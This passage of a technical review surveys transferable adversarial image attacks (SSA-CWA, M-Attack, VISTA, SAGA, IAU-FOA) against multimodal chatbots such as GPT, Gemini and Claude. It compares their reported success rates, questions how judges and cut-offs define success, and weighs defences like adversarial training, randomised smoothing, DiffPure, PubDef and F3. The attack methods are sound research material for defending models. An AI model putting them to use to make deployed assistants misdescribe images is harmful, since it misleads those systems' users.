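SSA-CWA still appears as a baseline, but other attacks have largely replaced it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy include it, while Nie et al. and Kwak et al. compare their attacks only with methods from 2025 and 2026.

The 4% to 7% success rates in the VISTA study are surprisingly low for SSA-CWA, which averaged 86% on GPT-4o two years earlier. SSA-CWA succeeded only 1% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, so newer target models don't explain the drop. M-Attack succeeded 69% of the time on the same model. SSA-CWA also changed pixel values by an average of about 15 levels, nearly twice as much as M-Attack, so its perturbation wasn't too small.

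The objective is a more likely explanation. For this baseline, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cite the Bard study, whose version only pushes the image's embedding away from the original. If they ran that version unchanged, they tested whether it could produce a target scene, which it was not designed to do. Liu and colleagues used a targeted version, with more CLIP encoders and easier targets. A fair comparison would use the same target photographs and encoders for SSA-CWA and M-Attack.

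Until someone runs that test, the low rates are weak evidence against SSA and CWA as ways of computing gradients. They do show that an attack designed to make a model describe an image wrongly can't be expected to make it give a description the attacker chose.

### What counts as success when the answer is text?

Unlike a classifier's label, a description can be partly right, so most of the 2026 studies use a language model to judge it. Usually, the victim model describes the altered image and the target image, and the judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as a success if the rating reaches a cut-off.

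Kwak and colleagues scored the same descriptions in several ways, which shows how much these choices matter. The table gives SAGA's success rate on GPT-5 mini:

| Judge | Cut-off | Success |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.3 | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.5 | 41% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.7 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.8 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 23% |

Changing only the cut-off can nearly quadruple the success rate, and changing only the judge can almost halve it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used a cut-off of 0.3, while Kwak and colleagues and Nie and colleagues used 0.5 for their main results. Comparing VISTA's 93% with O-Attack's 77.1% therefore gives only weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

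The same attack can even appear to succeed in one paper and fail in another. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) introduced PRAF-Attack and compared it with M-Attack. One of its tables lists far lower success rates for M-Attack than Nie and colleagues measured, although both studies used the same three CLIP encoders for it:

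| Victim | Success, Nie and colleagues | Success, PRAF-Attack paper | Average similarity, Nie and colleagues | Average similarity, PRAF-Attack paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.325 | 0.255 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 5.7% | 0.419 | 0.297 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 9.3% | 0.452 | 0.389 |

The average similarity doesn't depend on a cut-off, and it differs much less between the papers than the success rate does, so a stricter cut-off probably explains most of the gap in success rates. Another table in the PRAF-Attack paper has the same average similarities with even lower success rates, such as 0.2% on GPT-5.4, so that paper must have used more than one cut-off. Papers would be easier to compare if they reported the average similarity alongside the success rate, although the average still depends on the judge.

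M-Attack's evaluation uses a more concrete measure, which assigns three keywords to each target and counts how many the description matches. On GPT-5, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that VISTA matched at least one keyword 88% of the time and M-Attack 87%. But M-Attack matched at least two 63% of the time and VISTA only 35%, so VISTA's images often conveyed part of the target scene but not most of it.

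They also compared the judge's decisions with human ratings of 300 samples and found 93.7% agreement, which suggests that their cut-off of 0.3 is not far too lenient. However, this check applies only to their own judge and prompt, so it can't show which of the three judges used by Kwak and colleagues is right.

A similarity score also doesn't show whether the description still includes the original scene. If a model describes a photograph of a bird as a bird in a street market, the description could pass a threshold of 0.3 because of the market, even though the model identified the bird correctly. Scoring each description against the original photograph as well would distinguish descriptions that replace the original scene from those that only add to it.

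Some studies ask the model a yes-or-no question instead of having it describe the image freely. In one test, *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) asks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 whether the image is a photo of its true label, and counts "No" as a success. This test is untargeted, and a model that tends to answer "No" would inflate the success rate. The rate of "No" answers on unaltered images would show by how much.

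*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tests its attack, SimVLA, by having models judge whether an image and a text match. The attack succeeded 72.4% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini and 49.5% on GPT-5 mini. These rates may count some correct answers as successful attacks, because SimVLA alters the text as well as the image. If the new text no longer describes the image, a model is right to call the pair a mismatch.

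Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because every attack is tested with the same judge, cut-off and photographs. SAGA beat M-Attack and FOA-Attack under all three judges and at every cut-off that Kwak and colleagues tried. But rankings within a study can still change with the measure, as the keyword results for VISTA show.

### The newest victims

Success rates don't always fall with newer models. In tests by Kwak and colleagues, SAGA succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-4.1, 41% on GPT-5 mini and 12% on GPT-5.6 Luna. These OpenAI models also differ in size and purpose, so the decline may not be due to progress alone. On Google's models, the rate fell from 49% on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 35% on Gemini 3 Pro, then rose to 43% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

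*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports a 55.7% success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna for its feature-alignment attack, IAU-FOA, compared with 25.0% for the better of two recent baselines. The attack averaged 66.7% across five models (three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash). Its lead over the baselines was about 30 percentage points on the GPT-5.6 models, but only 7 on Claude Opus 5 and 10 on Gemini.

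The 12% and the 55.7% come from different attacks and evaluations, so they don't establish how vulnerable GPT-5.6 Luna is. They do show that it is risky to call a model robust because a few attacks failed on it. M-Attack and FOA-Attack reached only 9% and 8% on Luna in the tests by Kwak and colleagues. These results may not apply to the newer flagship models released since.

Letting a model reason for longer has not reliably protected it. With O-Attack, Nie and colleagues measured a success rate of 64% on GPT-5.5 without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. VISTA succeeded 64% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main test and 60% with extended thinking. Differences this small could be due to chance, but neither result suggests a large benefit. One likely reason is that the language model reasons from the encoder's output. If the attack makes the encoder represent a picture of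 a bird as a street market, further reasoning won't recover the bird.

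## Which defences reduce transfer?

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing stop most attacks built on a single ordinary surrogate. Methods that clean the image before classifying it are less dependable, because each removes some kinds of perturbation and leaves others. Attackers can also use robust models as surrogates, which work better than ordinary ones for attacking other robust models.

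### Adversarial training and its ensemble form

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the training data. For each batch of images, a short white-box attack on the current model approximates the inner maximum. An ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the attacked images. This training makes the model rely less on non-robust features, which attacks crafted on ordinary surrogates mostly exploit.

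When adversarial training uses a single-step attack, the model can learn to distort its own gradient so that the attack fails, without becoming robust. Ensemble adversarial training reduces this problem by taking some of the adversarial examples from other, fixed models, whose gradients the model being trained can't influence. SSA-CWA still succeeded against an Inception-ResNet v2 trained this way, so the protection is limited.

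### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. A perturbation tuned to one exact image has less effect on the result.

The method also comes with a guarantee. If a share $p$ of noisy copies, more than half, get the winning label, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

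can change the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and length means the square root of the summed squared changes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.32. But changing all 150,528 values of an image by 16/255 gives a perturbation of length 24.3, about 76 times as long. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the attacks in this literature, and only tests can show how well smoothing works against them.

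### Cleaning the image

JPEG compression rounds the DCT coefficients of each image block, most coarsely at high frequencies. If the rounding step for a frequency is 40 and a perturbation changes its coefficient from 0 to 15, JPEG rounds the coefficient back to 0. Changes at low frequencies are more likely to survive because the steps there are finer.

HGD (high-level representation guided denoiser) trains a network to remove perturbations. Training compares the classifier's responses to the cleaned and original images, because a small error left in the pixels can grow as it passes through the classifier. NRP (neural representation purifier) also trains a cleaning network, but it uses perturbations that distort an image's internal features, so it needs no labels.

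DiffPure uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It first adds noise $\eta$ to the suspect image $x'$:

$$x_{noisy} = \sqrt{a}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise, and ideally the perturbation with it. A smaller $a$ means more noise, which hides the perturbation better but also erases more of the picture.

### The benchmark's defence columns

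The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers all of these except JPEG compression and ensemble adversarial training. The first row below gives the lowest rate that any untargeted attack reached, as a rough guide to the defended model's clean error. This guide is less reliable for NRP because its lowest rate comes from one unusual attack.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | DiffPure | NRP | HGD |
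|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of any attack | 38.4% | 26.2% | 8.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | 39.7% | 26.2% | 8.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.4% | 13.3% | 58.5% | 17.9% |
| SSA | 46.0% | 36.5% | 35.0% | 75.3% | 72.9% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 41.2% | 44.3% | 81.6% | 86.7% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 69.4% | 88.9% | 92.5% | 98.1% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 85.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 93.2% |

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing reduce transfer most. When we correct for the errors in the first row, MEF overturns only about 15% of the adversarially trained model's correct answers and 20% of the smoothed model's. DiffPure stops the weaker attacks but not the stronger ones. HGD offers little protection against any strong attack, and NRP often fails even against weak ones.

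DRA (distribution relevant attack) and OPS succeed against every defence much more often than typical single-surrogate attacks. DRA fools the adversarially trained model on about 53% of the images it had classified correctly, and the smoothed model on 81%. It fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. DRA may work against robust models because its perturbations change features that those models also need, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

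Targeted attacks almost always fail against several of the defences. Excluding OPS, whose targeted figures look unreliable, no attack succeeds more than 0.3% of the time against the adversarially trained model, 0.4% against randomised smoothing or 2.9% against DiffPure. Against NRP, one attack reaches 18.1% and the rest are at or below 3.5%. HGD is the exception, since L2T makes it output the target label 86.8% of the time.

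The rates are low partly because targeted transfer is difficult in general. But L2T succeeds far more often on undefended models, so these defences have an effect. The tests with 64 surrogates suggested that they may be weaker against large ensembles.

### Defences can overfit too

A defence may work only against perturbations like those it was designed to remove. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 transfer attacks and a PGD baseline against 11 defences, with epsilon at 16/255. The table shows four of the attacks. CDA uses a trained network to generate its perturbations, and RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate.

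| Defence | Accuracy before attack | PGD | DI | CDA | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 94.1% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 77.5% |
| HGD | 98.0% | 84.5% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 72.8% |
| NRP | 90.2% | 78.9% | 81.4% | 3.9% | 21.0% |
| DiffPure | 91.7% | 13.1% | 16.1% | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| Adversarial training | 77.8% | 22.1% | 22.9% | 26.0% | 62.0% |

NRP and DiffPure have opposite weaknesses. NRP removes CDA's smooth, low-frequency patterns, which resemble those in its training. DiffPure's fine-grained noise masks PGD's fine-grained perturbations but leaves much of a smooth pattern in place. Using both defences is an obvious thing to try, though their errors on ordinary images might add up.

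The adversarially trained model misclassified 22.2% of the images before any attack, and PGD and DI barely raised that error rate. RFA overturned about half of the model's correct answers, which shows how much an adversarially trained surrogate can help an attack.

Plain PGD had success rates near 100% against random resizing and padding and two other simple ways of altering the input. These defences appear useless here, but the rates suggest that they protected the same ResNet-50 that served as the surrogate, which would be a harder test than ordinary transfer. A difference in the protected classifier could also explain why PGD fooled HGD 84.5% of the time here, while iterative FGSM did so only 5.9% of the time in the 2026 benchmark.

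### Making gradients disagree

*TRS* trains several models that classify images together, and tries to stop one perturbation from fooling them all. For each pair of models, with losses $J_1$ and $J_2$, it adds two penalties to the training loss:

$$\lambda_a\left|\cos(\nabla J_1, \nabla J_2)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\hat x \text{ near } x}\left(\|\nabla J_1(\hat x)\|_2 + \|\nabla J_2(\hat x)\|_2\right)$$

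The first pushes the gradients towards right angles to each other, and the second encourages a smooth loss by keeping them small throughout a neighbourhood of the image.

The second penalty is needed because dissimilar gradients offer little protection without smoothness. A short calculation with the smoothness constant $\beta$ shows how much it matters. If an attacker moves the image a distance $r$ along the first model's gradient, the second model's loss rises by at most

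$$r\,\|\nabla J_2\|_2\cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta r^2$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and the second gradient has length 2. The left-hand term is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. At either angle, the other term is 2.5 if $\beta$ is 20, but only 0.125 if $\beta$ is 1.

TRS directly increases disagreement among the defender's own models, but not between those models and the attacker's surrogate, which the defender may never have seen.

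### Training against public models

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) train a model to resist attacks built on public surrogate models. They assume the attacker can download any public model but can't train one or send many queries to the victim.

Transfer attacks can be modelled as a game in which the attacker chooses a surrogate and an attack. In a small version with four surrogates, the defender trained a separate model against each and chose among them at random, which gave 73.0% accuracy when both sides played optimally. A single model trained against all four had at least 90.4% accuracy against each.

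The full defence, PubDef, uses one surrogate from each of several groups defined by how the models were trained, such as ordinary, adversarial or corruption-resistant training. It makes the training images in advance with PGD. The researchers then tested it against every combination of 24 public models and 11 attacks, and reported accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst attack |
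|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | not tested | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef also resisted attacks and surrogates that weren't used in its training. Its worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 70.6% for the combinations used in training and 63.0% for the rest. On CIFAR-10, TRS did no better than adversarial training alone, but on the harder CIFAR-100 it raised worst-case accuracy from 32.8% to 39.1%.

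These results depend on the perturbation limit, which was 4/255 in the ImageNet test. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit to 16/255, PGD fooled PubDef 48.7% of the time, DI fooled it 85.5% of the time and CDA fooled it 98.1% of the time. In the original study, an attack that averaged the logits of four surrogates was no stronger than the best single-surrogate attack, but Sitawarin and colleagues left more elaborate ensemble attacks such as CWA for future work.

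### Robust models as surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained models produce more transferable examples. They trained 36 architectures adversarially with a small limit of 2/255. For the main transfer test, they used standard and adversarially trained versions of four architectures as surrogates and of eight larger ones as victims. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with epsilon at 16/255. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer:

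| Surrogate | Standard victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates worked better against both kinds of victim. Awad and colleagues suggest that these surrogates rely on features that many models share. In their example, a standard network relied mainly on an ostrich's feather texture and the background, while the adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs.

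*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) is a larger study that tested nine attacks with 181 models. It also found that defended surrogates work better against defended victims, but unlike the earlier work, it found that undefended surrogates work better against undefended victims. On CIFAR-10, a typical defended surrogate raised the average error of defended victims to 21.3%, compared with 14.8% for undefended surrogates. For undefended victims, the error was 77.4% with undefended surrogates and 26.8% with the defended one.

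The perturbation limits may explain the disagreement. Awad and colleagues attacked mildly robust surrogates with a limit eight times the one used in training. Fenaux and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, the same limits as the benchmark that supplied their defended models. Perturbations that small may not change a robust surrogate's prediction, let alone an ordinary victim's.

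### The surrogate game

Fenaux and colleagues use these results in a game. The defender chooses a defended or undefended model, the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate, and the attacker's score is the victim's error rate. These are the scores on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, a close relative of VMI-FGSM:

| | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
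| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the attacker knows that the victim model is defended, the best choice is a defended surrogate, which produces an error rate of 36.41%. The defender can lower this slightly by secretly using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The average error rate is then 36.07% with either surrogate, so disclosing the choice of model raises it by 0.34 points. Disclosure raised the error rate in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 points.

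Letting the attacker choose the surrogate matters far more. When the attacker could also choose among all nine attacks, the attack added 3.73 times as many errors on CIFAR-10, and 2.15 times as many on ImageNet, as when only undefended surrogates were allowed. On CIFAR-10, defended models had an error rate of 12.28% without an attack. The best attack raised this to 16.89% with undefended surrogates (4.61 points) and to 29.47% with a defended surrogate (17.19 points). The total error rate therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10, and from 32.01% to about 36.2% on ImageNet.

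A defence tested only with ordinary surrogates, as in most of the 2026 benchmark, may therefore look stronger than it is. Publishing a robust model gives attackers a better surrogate for other robust models, but withholding one would probably change little. Many are already public, and Fenaux and colleagues found no clear link between how robust a defended surrogate was and how well its attacks transferred. Public robust models also help defenders. On CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy fell by 28.5 points when its developers left one kind of adversarially trained model out of its training.

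### Purification for multimodal models

Chatbots that read images need a defence that works on charts, documents and photographs alike, and a diffusion model trained on one kind of picture may distort the others. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, avoid this problem by using the multimodal model itself to clean the image. Their method, F3, has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the suspect image and record which parts of it the model attends to when it begins its answer.
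2. Compute how the suspect image's pixels would have to change to bring its attention closer to that pattern.
3. Change the pixels in that direction, by larger amounts where the gradient is larger.

The model doesn't usually answer correctly from the noisy copy, but its attention is closer to what it would be on the clean image. On questions about photographs, F3 raised the score of InstructBLIP, an open multimodal model, from 28.88 under attack to 52.52. DiffPure raised it to 61.64 but took about 50 times as long as the undefended model, compared with about four times for F3.

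When the attacker accounted for the defence, LLaVA-1.5 scored 60.23 with F3, 43.08 with random resizing and padding, and 33.02 with JPEG compression. All of these attacks used the protected model's own gradients, so the results don't show how well F3 would stop attacks transferred from CLIP surrogates, which are the main threat to commercial chatbots.

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) keeps the diffusion model but tries to use only as much diffusion time as each image needs. RobustCLIP instead fine-tunes the defended model on adversarial examples, which requires extra training but no cleaning step.

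### What the defences cost

The accuracy figures below come from different sets of images, so each should be compared only with its own baseline.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 63.0%, down from 80.4% | An attack at every training step, nothing extra in use |
| PubDef | 78.6%, down from 80.4% | About half the training time of adversarial training |
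| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9%, down from 96.3% | Several models to train and run |
| Randomised smoothing | Roughly 74%, estimated from the 2026 benchmark | Many classifications per image |
| JPEG compression | Depends on the quality setting | Very little |
| HGD | 98.0%, down from 100% | One extra network per image |
| NRP | 90.2%, down from 100% | One extra network per image |
| DiffPure | 91.7%, down from 100% | About 50 times the multimodal model's normal running time |
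| F3 | Score of 63.3, down from 76.0 | About four times the normal running time |

The defence lowers accuracy for every user but helps only on attacked images, so its value depends on how common attacks are. In the CIFAR-10 results for VNI-FGSM, defended models had an error rate 6.3 points higher on clean images and about 56 points lower on attacked ones. If every error matters equally, the defence reduces total errors only when more than about 10% of inputs are attacks, or about 16% on ImageNet. The threshold would be much lower for a system in which a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

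### Attackers who can inspect the model

An attacker with the victim's parameters can use any transferred image and can also search for better ones. A model's accuracy under transfer attacks is therefore only an upper bound on its accuracy under the strongest white-box attack with the same perturbation limit.

A defence can stop transferred attacks and still leave the model vulnerable to white-box ones. In the approximation by Demontis and colleagues, the fraction of the white-box increase in loss that transfers is the cosine between the surrogate's and victim's gradients. A defence can lower this cosine without shrinking the victim's gradient, which determines the white-box increase. If the cosine falls to 0.02, the white-box step is still 50 times as effective as the transferred one.

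PubDef beat adversarial training against transferred images, but a white-box PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. An attacker without access to its parameters who could send 1,000 queries reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%. Adding noise to the inputs raised this to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 88.9%.

A good white-box result can also be misleading if the attack used in the test was weak. DiffPure's original evaluation reported better white-box robustness than adversarial training, yet Zhao and colleagues fooled it 62.0% of the time with CDA and 69.4% with RFA. Unless the larger perturbation limit explains these success rates, the attacks in the original evaluation must have failed to find perturbations that work.

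Sitawarin and colleagues recommend PubDef only where the developer can keep the model's parameters secret and limit queries. Even then, a well-funded attacker could collect images, pay people to label them and train a private surrogate that the defended model was not trained against.
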